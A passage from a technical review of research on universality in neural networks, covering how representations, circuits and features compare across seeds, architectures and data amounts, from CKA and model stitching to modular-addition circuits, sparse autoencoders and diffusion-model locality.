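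The linear model explains agreement without using volume or the optimiser's path, because its loss has only one lowest point, which depends on the data. A deep network could memorise its training data, and the theory doesn't explain why memorisation stops at a particular sample size. Wang and colleagues found that this size depends on the network's capacity and the resolution of the images. They trained every network for 50,000 steps, so the amount of training may matter too. Architecture also affected agreement somewhat, since transformers trained on separate samples agreed more than UNets did at every sample size.

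The researchers also divided a dataset so that the two halves had different averages or variances. Models trained on these halves agreed much less. This result is consistent with their theory but is weak evidence for it, because any learner that picks up the differences between the halves should produce different images.

### Classifiers that learn or memorise

Comparisons of diffusion models show whether networks behave alike, but not whether their internal representations match. The classifier studies in this section, from 2018 to 2023, compare representations directly.

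In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018), Morcos, Raghu and Bengio trained two groups of five networks on CIFAR-10, one with the correct labels and the other with randomly shuffled labels that were the same for all five networks. Both groups reached almost zero training loss. The researchers compared layers using canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds combinations of the units in one layer that correlate as strongly as possible with combinations of the units in another.

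Early layers were as similar among networks trained on shuffled labels as among networks trained on correct labels, possibly because features such as edges are useful whatever the labels are. In later layers, the networks trained on correct labels were much more similar to one another. Networks that had memorised the shuffled labels differed from one another as much as they differed from networks trained on correct labels. Within each group, the networks gave almost identical outputs on the training images, but only those trained on correct labels gave similar outputs on test images.

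This comparison shows that sharing a training landscape isn't enough to make networks similar. The five networks that memorised had the same architecture, images and labels, and all fitted the data, yet they differed in their later layers and on new images. The volume account predicts this because no simple function fits random labels, so the probability is spread across many complicated functions and different seeds should lead to different ones. An optimiser that favours simple functions would have the same effect. The data also matter, since changing only the labels changed how similar the networks were.

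The two groups differed in test accuracy, because networks trained on random labels can't do better than chance on new images. Morcos and colleagues' finding that wider networks agree more has the same problem. Across networks of different widths, the correlation between test accuracy and the CCA distance between seeds was −0.96, so more accurate networks tended to be more similar across seeds. A wide layer of random features can also look similar across seeds without any learning, as Morcos and colleagues suggest in their discussion of infinitely wide networks.

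They also trained 200 networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, using different seeds and learning rates. The networks' eighth-layer representations fell into five distinct groups. This favours the view that the training path affects the representation over the view that volume alone determines it, because the learning rate is not part of the landscape.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, pointed out that CCA can't measure similarity meaningfully if a layer has more dimensions than there are images used for the comparison. With 1,000 units and 500 images, for instance, a linear map can usually turn one layer's activations into any other set of activations, so even unrelated layers appear to match. Morcos and colleagues reduced the number of dimensions by averaging each filter's activations over the whole image. Kornblith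 and colleagues found that CKA was better at identifying corresponding layers in networks trained from different seeds.

### Networks that are large for their data

In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) used CKA to compare every pair of layers within a residual network. Very wide or deep networks had long runs of layers with nearly identical representations, which they called block structure. With less training data, block structure appeared in narrower networks too, so it seems to depend on how large the network is relative to its dataset.

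The representations inside these blocks differed greatly between seeds, while the layers outside them were more alike. Together, the two findings suggest that training on less data would make representations less similar across seeds. This is an inference, because the comparison between seeds varied the width and depth of the networks, not the size of the dataset.

The disagreement may also matter less than the scores suggest. In these blocks, a single direction accounts for most of the variation in the activations, so a CKA score mainly reflects whether that direction matches. Nguyen and colleagues could remove some layers in a block with little effect on test accuracy. Two networks that rely on similar features might therefore receive a low score because of a direction that contributes little to the task.

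Nguyen and colleagues also trained 100 deep, narrow networks and 100 shallower, wider ones on CIFAR-10. The two groups had statistically indistinguishable average accuracy, but they tended to misclassify different images, and the differences were much larger than chance would produce. Both groups had the same training images, so the data alone can't explain the differences, but the architecture could, either directly or through its effect on the loss landscape.

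### Features from more data in weaker networks

If a network trained on little data learns a rough version of the features it would learn from more data, its back half should be able to use the better version. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, tested this by using a trained layer to connect the front half of a network trained on more images to the back half of one trained on fewer. The hybrid did better than the network that supplied the back half. It did badly when the front half was untrained, so the connecting layer wasn't learning the task by itself.

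They also stitched together networks trained from different seeds on CIFAR-10. This increased the error by at most three percentage points, even though CKA scores between networks that differed only in their seeds varied widely and could be as low as 0. Networks trained on different subsets of the data were also compatible. The results fit the idea that the data contain features that any competent learner will find. But the stitched networks' shared architecture and their training by gradient descent could also have contributed to their compatibility.

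Useless units are one cause of such differences between CKA and stitching. If we add 1,000 random units to a layer, its CKA score with the original layer falls, but stitching still works because the connecting layer can ignore the extra units. Bansal and colleagues consider this an advantage of stitching, since stitching reflects only the information that helps with the task.

Stitching can also overstate how similar two networks' representations are. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that hybrids of small residual networks could reach high accuracy even when they joined layers far apart, as long as the front part ended at a later layer than the one it replaced. A later layer has already done more processing, so we wouldn't expect its representation to match the earlier one. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the connecting layer produces a different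 representation that works equally well. If this also happens with networks trained on different amounts of data, the hybrids' high accuracy shows that the front part provides useful information, but not that both networks had learned the same features.

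## Comparisons of learned features and circuits

Two networks can have similar activations overall and still compute their answers by different steps. Stitching can't detect this, because the back half of a network can use the information it receives regardless of how the front half computed it. For a stricter test, researchers can compare features (the quantities a network represents internally) and circuits (the connections that compute them). Tracing circuits in a large network is slow and uncertain, so the clearest evidence comes from small networks that learn arithmetic, where researchers can read most of the algorithm from the weights.

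### Addition on a clock face

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Researchers often use addition modulo 59, so the network receives two numbers $a$ and $b$ from 0 to 58 and outputs one of 59 answers. Each number is an arbitrary symbol with its own list of adjustable weights, called its embedding, so nothing in the input shows that 4 comes after 3.

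After training, the embeddings often lie on circles. On a circle with frequency $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $2\pi ka/59$. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, describe how a network can add numbers with such a circle, a method that Nanda and colleagues had found earlier:

1. Look up the positions of $a$ and $b$ on the circle, each given by a cosine and a sine.
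2. Add the two angles. This requires multiplication, because $\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y$.
3. Give each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos\big(2\pi k(a+b-c)/59\big)$.

With one frequency, the correct answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.994, so networks usually add up the scores from several frequencies. One of Zhong and colleagues' networks used frequencies 3, 17 and 44, for which the formula gives the correct answer a total of 3 and every other answer at most 1.94.

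The frequencies vary between seeds, which is possible because of a symmetry in clock addition. If $a+b=c$ on the clock, then $3a+3b=3c$. So if we give each number the embedding that used to belong to three times that number, and do the same for the answers, the network still adds correctly, but its frequency changes from $k$ to $3k$. Because 59 is prime, such a relabelling can turn any frequency into any other. On the complete addition table, the networks before and after relabelling have the same loss and equally large basins. The landscape for the complete table therefore gives no frequency an advantage, so which frequencies a network learns must depend on the starting weights or the order of the data.

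Even circular embeddings don't always appear, though *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls them a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. Among the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to perfect accuracy on new pairs, only 34% passed a strict test for circular embeddings, and among deeper ones the share was between 6% and 12%. Some of the networks that failed the test arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve.

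### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong and colleagues found a second algorithm, which they named the Pizza; they call the first one the Clock. The Pizza averages the positions of $a$ and $b$ instead of adding their angles. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network can find the sum from the line the midpoint is on. This requires computing only absolute values, which ReLU units do easily.

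The weakness is that opposite numbers have their midpoint at the centre, where all the lines cross. On an ordinary clock, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have the same midpoint but different sums. The score for an answer is now

$$\Big|\cos\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{59}\Big|\,\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{59},$$

and the first factor is close to zero for nearly opposite numbers. Extra frequencies help, because numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. When the researchers reduced a Pizza network's embeddings to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%. A Clock network with three circles got them all right.

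The architecture strongly influenced which algorithm appeared. Transformers contain attention, which controls how much each position in the input draws on the others and can perform the multiplication that the Clock needs. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention and found that networks learned the Pizza when it was weak and the Clock when it was strong. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the Clock. Changing the attention changes the landscape, so this result doesn't count against the landscape proposal, but it shows that two networks can give the same answers to all 3,481 possible sums using different algorithms. The researchers also obtained a Pizza from a wide network with full attention after several tries, which suggests that the seed matters too.

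Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, deny that the Clock and the Pizza are separate circuits. They studied all the first-layer units with the same frequency as a group. Before the ReLU, each unit computes roughly a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$. If the two waves have the same phase in every unit, the group's activations form a flat disc, as in the Pizza. If the phases are independent, the activations form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, in four dimensions. Networks formed the disc whether their attention was fixed or trainable, and so did a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a Clock. A network that received the two embeddings side by side, instead of added together, formed the torus. Since the disc is a linear projection of the torus, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that networks universally learn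 either the torus or a projection of it.

This weakens the case for two algorithms, at least in the first layer. But Zhong and colleagues also found a difference in the outputs that a shared first-layer shape doesn't explain. On a scale where a low value means the score of the correct answer depends heavily on $a-b$, their typical Pizza network scored 0.17 and their typical Clock network 0.85. Projecting the torus onto the disc also loses information, because opposite pairs that are separate on the torus all land on the centre of the disc. Networks in this one family can therefore have different weaknesses.

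McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose a more general description, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. Several numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both. Similarly, in their account, each unit responds to a group of candidate answers that are close together on its circle, and several frequencies together leave only one possible answer. They report that this description fits transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers.

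A description this general risks being true of any network that adds correctly, so it matters that it also predicts how many frequencies a network should learn. The number should grow like the logarithm of the number of hours, $n$. McCracken and colleagues prove that if frequencies are chosen at random, five for $n=59$ and nine for $n=5{,}900$ are enough to give a 90% chance that every wrong answer scores at least 10% below the right one. The networks they trained did show logarithmic growth, except for one type with a single hidden layer and no trainable embeddings. That type learns about $n/2$ frequencies, and they don't know why.

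### A family with different members

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the comparison to other mathematical groups, such as the 120 ways of reordering five cards. The network receives two reorderings and must name the single reordering that has the same effect as doing both in turn. Each reordering can be assigned a matrix so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the reorderings. Several such assignments exist. They are called representations (in a different sense from a layer's activations), and they play the role that frequencies play in addition. One gives each reordering the number 1 if it takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. Another uses matrices with four rows and columns.

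Chughtai and colleagues concluded that all their networks look up these matrices, multiply them and output the answer that matches the product. But networks with the same architecture, trained with 50 different seeds, learned different sets of representations. Most learned two, typically the 1-or-−1 representation and one of the four-dimensional ones, and some learned more. The researchers call this weak universality, meaning that networks learn different solutions from the same family. Strong universality would mean that every network learns the same features and circuits.

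Relabelling can't explain all the differences here, because no relabelling of the card orders turns a single number into a four-by-four matrix. Some seeds therefore learned features of a different kind on the same task. The networks also learned one four-dimensional representation more often than another that performs better for the same size of weights, so they didn't simply learn the most economical features. A landscape theory could still explain how often each representation appears if the frequencies followed from volumes, but Chughtai and colleagues didn't measure those volumes.

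Researchers also disagree about what these networks compute. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and colleagues examined networks trained on the same task under identical conditions and found circuits based on cosets, which are sets of related group elements, instead of matrix multiplication. If two teams can find different algorithms in the same kind of network, some reported differences between networks may come from how researchers describe them. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that coset-like circuits will appear for every group, but they haven't tested the groups between the extremes of clock arithmetic and permutations.

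### Learning from part of the table

The fraction of the table in the training set affects whether training favours a general algorithm over memorisation. Chughtai and colleagues found that their networks first memorised the training pairs and then gradually built the general circuit, with weight decay as the main pressure towards smaller weights. Both circuits fit the training data, but a memorising circuit has to store every pair, so it presumably needs larger weights as the training set grows, while the general circuit does not. We would therefore expect weight decay to favour memorisation below some fraction of the table.

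It is less clear whether training on a smaller fraction of the pairs would also favour a different general circuit. Zhong and colleagues always trained on 80% of the pairs, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues on 90%. These are large samples, so the most detailed evidence about circuits provides little information about limited data.

Training on a sample also breaks the symmetry between frequencies. Multiplying every number by three maps the complete table to itself but maps a random sample to a different one. Some frequencies may therefore fit the training pairs slightly better than others. If this effect is strong enough, networks trained from different seeds on the same small training set could learn the same frequencies more often, even if those frequencies have no advantage on the complete table.

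### Neurons and attention heads in language models

Nobody has a full list of the circuits possible in language models, so researchers match parts of one network with parts of another. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared units in five GPT-2 models that differed only in their seeds, using 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Only 1–5% of units consistently responded to the same inputs across models. The models may still share many features, because a model can spread one feature over many units. A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), found that units that match across models appear early in training and that disabling them significantly increases the loss.

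For *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained up to 50 copies of each small language model from different seeds. They matched every attention head, which determines how much each token draws on other tokens, with the most similar head in the same layer of another copy. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. Heads in the middle layers were generally the least stable.

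The activations that pass from layer to layer were more stable across seeds than the heads. Networks may therefore reach similar representations while dividing the computation differently among their heads. Weight decay made the heads considerably more similar across seeds, as it does for the hidden layers of the linear network that adds two numbers.

### Autoencoders that disagree about the same network

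Many researchers look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first. It rebuilds each list of activations $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary,

$$h\approx b+\sum_i z_i\,e_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant list, the $e_i$ are the dictionary's directions and nearly all the amounts $z_i$ are zero. Each direction counts as a candidate feature, and researchers interpret it by looking at the text that makes its $z_i$ large.

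Differences between learned features can come from the autoencoder rather than the language model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same language model, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the autoencoder's seed. They counted two features as shared if both their input and output weights matched closely. The autoencoders shared 42% of their features for Pythia 160M, a small model, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, where the dictionary was larger. Each comparison used only one language model, so all of the differences came from the autoencoders. A similar overlap between autoencoders for two separate language models would therefore not show that the models differ.

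Much of the disagreement between runs may be about how to divide up the same space. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. Under a looser matching rule than Paulo and Belrose's, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average, though most features appeared in either nearly every run or almost none. Removing the unstable features had little effect on the reconstruction or on GPT-2's predictions, and together these features spanned much the same space in every run. Sets of features can span the same space even if the individual features don't match. For example, an equal mixture of three perpendicular directions has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with each of them, below the usual threshold of 0.7, but three such mixtures can span exactly the same space as the original directions.

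An autoencoder is also a neural network, so training it on less data tests the original question on a smaller scale. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens, all for the language model Gemma-2-2B. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to the reference, but only 2% of features strictly matched, rising to 29% with 50 million tokens. This supports Skalse's doubt, since a network with limited data performed nearly as well but learned mostly different features. But some of the mismatch would probably remain with full data, since Paulo and Belrose's autoencoders disagreed after 8 billion tokens.

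Automatic searches for circuits have a similar problem. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports three runs of such a search on the same language models. In Pythia 70M, 87% of the connections found under only one of five input conditions appeared in just one run. Of the connections found under all five conditions, 82% appeared in all three runs. Researchers who compare two models using a single search of each could mistake the unstable connections for real differences between the models.

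### How finely to define the same feature

One could reply that these differing features and circuits belong to a single family whose members are related by symmetry. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues this for language models, based on experiments with a two-layer transformer and Pythia 70M. It counts two networks' features as the same if a rotation aligns their directions. The different frequencies in modular addition are similarly related, but by relabelling instead of rotation.

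This definition needs a safeguard because, in a space with 500 dimensions, a rotation can line up any 400 perpendicular directions with any other 400, whatever they represent. A match is therefore convincing only if the rotation also lines up features that researchers didn't use to find the rotation.

If the reply is right, it supports the landscape proposal. Symmetries leave the loss unchanged, so the landscape contains the whole family. A theory of the landscape could then predict the family, while the seed determines which member a run learns. Hoogland's analogy with physics requires little more than that, since materials that follow the same laws near a critical point still differ in detail.

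But some circuits differ by more than a symmetry such as a relabelling or rotation. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) studies a three-layer transformer in which three different circuits could continue a repeated sequence, and examines how the starting weights affect which one the model learns. The experiment confined training to a seven-dimensional surface that contains those circuits, so it doesn't show how often ordinary training would lead to different circuits. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), a transformer trained from one seed matched brackets using attention in the first layer instead of the second, with comparable accuracy on distant brackets.

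Networks can therefore have the same loss and behaviour but different circuits, so whether the landscape explains universality depends on which differences are ignored. The landscape may be enough if networks count as similar whenever they use waves to add, but not if they must also use the same waves, even when they are trained on the complete addition table.

The volume reading can avoid this problem by predicting how often each circuit appears instead of which one a given run learns. On a complete table with 59 hours, symmetry already implies that every frequency should be equally common across seeds if the starting weights treat all the numbers alike. A clock with 66 hours would be a better test. McCracken and colleagues found that networks trained on it learn frequencies that share a factor with 66 more often than others, and relabelling the numbers can't turn one kind into the other.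 A theory of volume would have to predict the size of that difference.

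## Experiments and observations that vary architecture and data

On the complete addition table for a 59-hour clock, every frequency works equally well, so the seed determines which ones a network learns. Photographs and text are less symmetrical. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, and "December" appears near "ski" more often than "August" does. Regularities like these might favour certain features so strongly that every network learns them, whatever its seed or architecture. Alternatively, the architecture might favour some features before training starts. To separate these possibilities, researchers change either the architecture or the data and keep the other as fixed as they can.

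### Assumptions built into an architecture

A fully connected layer that turns a grey image of 32 by 32 pixels into 1,024 activations has a separate weight for every pixel in each activation, or about a million weights. A convolutional layer can produce the same number of activations with a single filter of nine weights, which it applies around each pixel in turn. This restricts the layer so that each activation depends only on nearby pixels (locality) and shifting the image shifts the activations by the same amount (translation symmetry). A transformer cuts the image into patches and can combine any patch with any other from its first layer, so it has no built-in locality beyond the patches themselves.

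A thought experiment shows why these restrictions matter when data are scarce. Suppose we rearrange the pixels of every training and test image in the same random order. A fully connected network whose starting weights are all drawn independently from one distribution will do just as well on the scrambled images, on average over seeds, because renumbering its first-layer weights exactly undoes the scrambling. A convolutional network would probably do much worse, because its filters would combine unrelated pixels. The fully connected network therefore starts with no bias towards combining neighbouring pixels and has to learn one from its training images. This may be why the convolutional network in Fan and colleagues' experiments did better than the fully connected one when trained on few images. More images provide more evidence about which pixels belong together, so we would expect the architectures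 to differ less.

Built-in locality doesn't necessarily make networks more alike, though, since Wang and colleagues' transformers agreed more closely than their UNets.

### Predicting a convolutional network's images

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, calculated which image denoiser has the lowest training loss among those that obey locality and translation symmetry. Without these restrictions, the denoiser with the lowest loss outputs a weighted average of whole training images and can only reproduce those images.

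With translation symmetry alone, the best denoiser treats every shifted copy of a training image as another training image, so it can generate only shifted copies. With locality alone, it calculates each pixel from the patch around that pixel. Different parts of a picture can then come from different training images, but each part stays where it was in the original. With both restrictions, a part can come from anywhere in any training image. In its simplest form, the best output for the pixel at position $x$ is

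$$f_x(y)=\frac{\sum_p p_0\,e^{-\|y_x-p\|^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_p e^{-\|y_x-p\|^2/2\sigma^2}},$$

where $y_x$ is the patch of the noisy image around that pixel, $p$ runs over every patch of the same size in the training set, and $p_0$ is the central pixel of $p$. This is the memorising formula with patches in place of whole images. For 50,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels, the sum has about 51 million patches.

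As the noise disappears, the closest patch gets all the weight. Kamb and Ganguli proved that, if the process settles down, every pixel of the finished image equals the centre of the training patch that best matches its surroundings. The image is a mosaic of overlapping pieces from the training set. For example, suppose the training set has one black image and one white one, and the patches are 3 by 3 pixels. The memorising denoiser can produce only those two images, while the local one can produce any black-and-white image in which each pixel has the majority colour of the nine pixels centred on it. If the edges wrap around, any pattern of vertical stripes at least two pixels wide satisfies this rule, and there are about 4.9 million such patterns for images of 32 by 32 pixels.

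Convolutional networks usually add a border of zeros around an image, which reveals how close a pixel is to the edge. Kamb and Ganguli therefore adjusted the formula so that patches near the edge match only training patches at a similar position relative to the edge.

The test of the theory used a small residual network (ResNet) and a UNet, trained on four datasets, including CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The network and the formula started from the same noise, and the table compares the images they produced. It shows the median $r^2$ over 100 images, where $r^2$ is the squared correlation between the two images' pixel values.

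| Network and dataset | Patch formula | Memorising formula |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, MNIST | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| ResNet, Fashion-MNIST | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| ResNet, CelebA | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| UNet, MNIST | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| UNet, Fashion-MNIST | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| UNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| UNet, CelebA | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| UNet with attention, CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 0.48 |

The formula also reproduced the networks' mistakes. When generating pictures of clothing, both sometimes produced trousers with three legs or tops with three sleeves. According to the theory, this happens because the patches are less than about five pixels wide late in the process, so distant parts of a garment develop without information about each other.

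On faces, the two architectures learned different things. The UNet's images fitted best when patches had to stay in their original positions, with an $r^2$ of 0.90 against 0.85 when they could move. Each output of the ResNet depends on a square of at most 17 by 17 pixels, so in the middle of a face it can't depend on position in the image. The UNet can use the whole image, which helps with faces because eyes and mouths have regular positions. On the other datasets, Kamb and Ganguli found no sign that the UNet used positions away from the edge.

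Attention breaks the assumption of locality, and the match was correspondingly worse for the UNet with attention. That network often seemed to turn part of the predicted mosaic into a recognisable object. *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers* (2026) derives a similar formula for other tasks where a network must recover an image from an incomplete or distorted measurement.

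The patch formula doesn't depend on the random seed, so it predicts that separate runs on the same training set will agree, even if the set is small, as long as each run gets close to the lowest loss its architecture allows. Networks trained on separate small samples could still disagree because they would build their images from different patches. Kamb and Ganguli tested the formula on standard datasets and did not vary the number of training images.

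The theory also can't predict the patch size at each noise level. Kamb and Ganguli had to choose it by comparing the formula with the trained network, and the UNet's architecture doesn't impose small patches. They suggest that a network may use the largest patches for which it can represent the solution with a reasonable number of weights, but they say this needs more work.

### Locality that comes from the photographs

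In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) pointed out that transformers also generate new images, although their architecture imposes neither restriction. They proposed instead that networks learn to use nearby pixels because nearby pixels are correlated in photographs.

The best linear denoiser shows how this works, since its architecture has no built-in locality. As in Wang and colleagues' theory, it keeps more of the input in the directions in which the data vary more. Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Their shared brightness then varies a lot (with a variance of 1.9) and their difference varies little (0.1). If the noise has a variance of 0.5, the best estimate of the first pixel is

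$$0.48\,y_1+0.31\,y_2,$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the noisy values. If the noise variance is only 0.01, the estimate is $0.95\,y_1+0.04\,y_2$. A pixel with no correlation to the first would get no weight at either noise level. The denoiser therefore depends on correlated pixels, and it depends on them less as the noise fades. This would explain why Kamb and Ganguli's patches had to shrink as an image took shape.

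Lukoianov and colleagues measured how much each output pixel of a trained network changes when an input pixel changes. On the varied images of CIFAR-10, each output pixel depended mostly on nearby input pixels. On a set of centred faces, it also depended on distant ones. For example, an output pixel in one eye could depend on the other eye. These patterns were similar across architectures and close to those of the linear denoiser.

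Their most direct evidence comes from changing the pixel statistics of the training images too slightly for a person to notice. With these edits, they could make a trained model depend on almost any pattern of distant pixels they chose. Because the experiment changes the data but not the architecture, it is better evidence about the cause than a formula that happens to match a network's output.

They also compared how well different formulas predict a UNet's images. The linear denoiser did better than earlier methods based on the memorising formula, including Kamb and Ganguli's. The best predictions came from using Kamb and Ganguli's method with patches determined by the data's correlations. In their revised abstract, Lukoianov and colleagues write that architecture influences the quality of the images, but that its main role is to capture the locality already present in the data.

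*Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood, 2026) puts these methods into one framework. Earlier formulas either counted a pixel fully or ignored it. This paper lets each pixel's weight vary smoothly and fits the weights to match a trained denoiser. On CIFAR-10 this improved all three formulas tested, and the one using square patches improved the most. Because the weights were fitted to the network's own outputs, the result describes the network's behaviour more accurately but does not show what caused it.

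The correlation account also has to explain why training doesn't lead to memorisation, since memorisation gives the lowest training loss. Lukoianov and colleagues argue that training examples almost never cover some of the inputs that matter for new images. If two colour images of 32 by 32 pixels differ by about 0.5 at each value, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to the first, the probability density of the result is more than $10^{16{,}000}$ times lower at the second image than at the first. The training loss formally depends on the denoiser's output near the second image, but no real training run would sample an input there. The memorising denoiser would replace a slightly noisy new photograph with the nearest training image, while trained networks keep most of the photograph's coarse structure.

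So the loss landscape defined by the exact average over all noise can differ in practice from the one estimated from samples during training. The exact loss has a unique best function, but the samples leave the outputs for many new images almost unconstrained, much as a small classification dataset does.

Correlations between pixels are less reliable when measured from few images. Two unrelated pixels typically have a chance correlation of about 0.1, positive or negative, in a sample of 100 images, and about 0.01 in a sample of 10,000. A network without built-in locality could learn chance correlations between distant pixels, while a convolutional network with a small receptive field could not. Architecture may therefore matter more when data are scarce, even if the data determine the pattern when they are plentiful. Repeating the editing experiment with different architectures and training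 sets of a few hundred images would test this.

### Simple statistics first

Classifiers also seem to learn mainly from averages and correlations early in training. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, derived the order of learning for a network with a single unit. At first the weights point along the difference between the two classes' average inputs. They then adjust to how the inputs vary together within each class, and only later to more complicated statistics.

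Suppose the first of two pixels is brighter by 1 on average in one class than in the other, while the second has the same average in both. Within each class, the pixels follow bell curves, each with a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. A classifier that uses only the averages ignores the second pixel and misclassifies about 31% of images. One that also uses the correlation subtracts 0.9 times the second pixel from the first, which cancels most of the variation they share and reduces the error rate to about 13%.

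To look for the same order in a deep network, Refinetti and colleagues replaced the CIFAR-10 training images with three sets of artificial ones. The crudest set matched the real images only in the average and covariance of each class, so its images looked nothing like photographs. A generative adversarial network produced the second set, and a diffusion model produced the third, which was the most realistic. The researchers trained the same residual network on each set from the same starting weights and tested it on real CIFAR-10 images.

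The network trained on the crudest images was as accurate as one trained on the real images for about the first 50 steps. The match lasted about 1,000 steps for the second set of images and about 2,000 for the third. The same general pattern appeared in other convolutional networks, in vision transformers, and in networks pretrained on ImageNet.

The result suggests that different architectures could agree early in training because they all learn the same simple statistics. A small sample also estimates these statistics best, so networks with limited data may agree more on coarse features than on fine ones, as Wang and colleagues' theory predicts for diffusion models. The match in accuracy is only indirect evidence for this.

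### Circles and curves from word counts

Language models often arrange the months in a circle and historical years along a curve. A linear formula can also recover a city's latitude and longitude from a model's activations. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traced all three patterns to how often words appear near each other.

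Their theory is about word embedding models such as word2vec, which learn a list of numbers for every word only from counts of word pairs. Let $P_i$ be how often word $i$ appears and $P_{ij}$ how often words $i$ and $j$ appear near each other. The strength of their association is

$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\frac12(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)} .$$

This value is zero if the words appear together as often as chance would predict, and about 0.67 if they appear together twice as often. Earlier work showed that training finds the strongest patterns in this table, which are its leading eigenvectors. An embedding with 100 dimensions contains roughly the 100 strongest patterns, each scaled by the square root of its strength.

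If the association between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, moving every month forward by one leaves the table unchanged. The patterns in any table with this symmetry are waves, and every wave except the constant one and the fastest comes as a sine and a cosine of equal strength.

The four seasons are the smallest example. If each season has an association of 1 with itself, 0 with its neighbours and −0.6 with the opposite season, the two strongest patterns in the table of associations separate spring from autumn and summer from winter, with equal strength. A two-dimensional embedding keeps these two patterns, so it places the seasons at the corners of a square, in order. With 12 months, the two slowest waves, with one cycle per year, place the months on a circle.

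Faster waves add ripples. For many evenly spaced words around the year, if the association decays exponentially with distance, the wave with $n$ cycles per year has amplitude

$$a_n=\sqrt{\frac{2s}{1+\pi^2n^2s^2}},$$

where $s$ is the distance, in half-years, over which the association falls by a factor of $e$. If $s=1$, the second and third waves have 52% and 35% of the first one's amplitude. A picture of the two strongest dimensions therefore shows a circle, and further dimensions show ripples. Years don't wrap around, so their waves have slightly different frequencies and trace an open curve.

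This explains why separate runs represent the months the same way but can learn different frequencies for modular addition. The table of month associations lacks the symmetry that makes every frequency equally good for addition. Multiplying the months' positions by five, for instance, would put January and February five months apart, but words for distant months appear together less often than words for neighboring months. The slow wave is therefore the strongest, and separate runs should all learn it.

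Karkada and colleagues found close matches to the predicted shapes for months and years in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and inside a large language model. For 48 US states, they calculated what the patterns would look like if association depended only on the distance between states. Word embeddings, text embedding models and a language model all had similar patterns, which varied slowly across the map. The theory also predicts that when a linear formula is used to recover a year from the strongest $r$ waves, the squared error should fall roughly as $1/r$, and it did in the Wikipedia embeddings.

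In another test, they deleted all the associations between months from the Wikipedia table. The table covered 25,000 words, so this removed 144 of its 625 million entries. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still arranged the months in a circle in the right order. (The researchers left "May" out of the comparison, since the word has other meanings.)

The circle survives because many other words are seasonal. "December" and "January" both appear near "ski", and "July" and "August" near "beach". The researchers could recover the order using only the months and a handful of strongly seasonal words. They could not when they replaced the seasonal words with the number words "one" to "seventeen". They also proved that, in a simplified model with one seasonal variable, the effect of deleting a fixed number of entries shrinks to zero as the vocabulary grows.

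This result suggests that universality could hold with limited data, since two networks could learn the same circular arrangement of months from texts that never mention two months together. But the experiment removed only a tiny part of the statistics of a very large body of text, so it doesn't show how small that body could be before the circle disappears.

The theory is derived for word embeddings, and its agreement with large language models is an observation. Language models also adjust a word's representation to its context. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the months' representations become more circular from layer to layer. The theory doesn't explain this or the geometry of hierarchies, such as kinds of animals.

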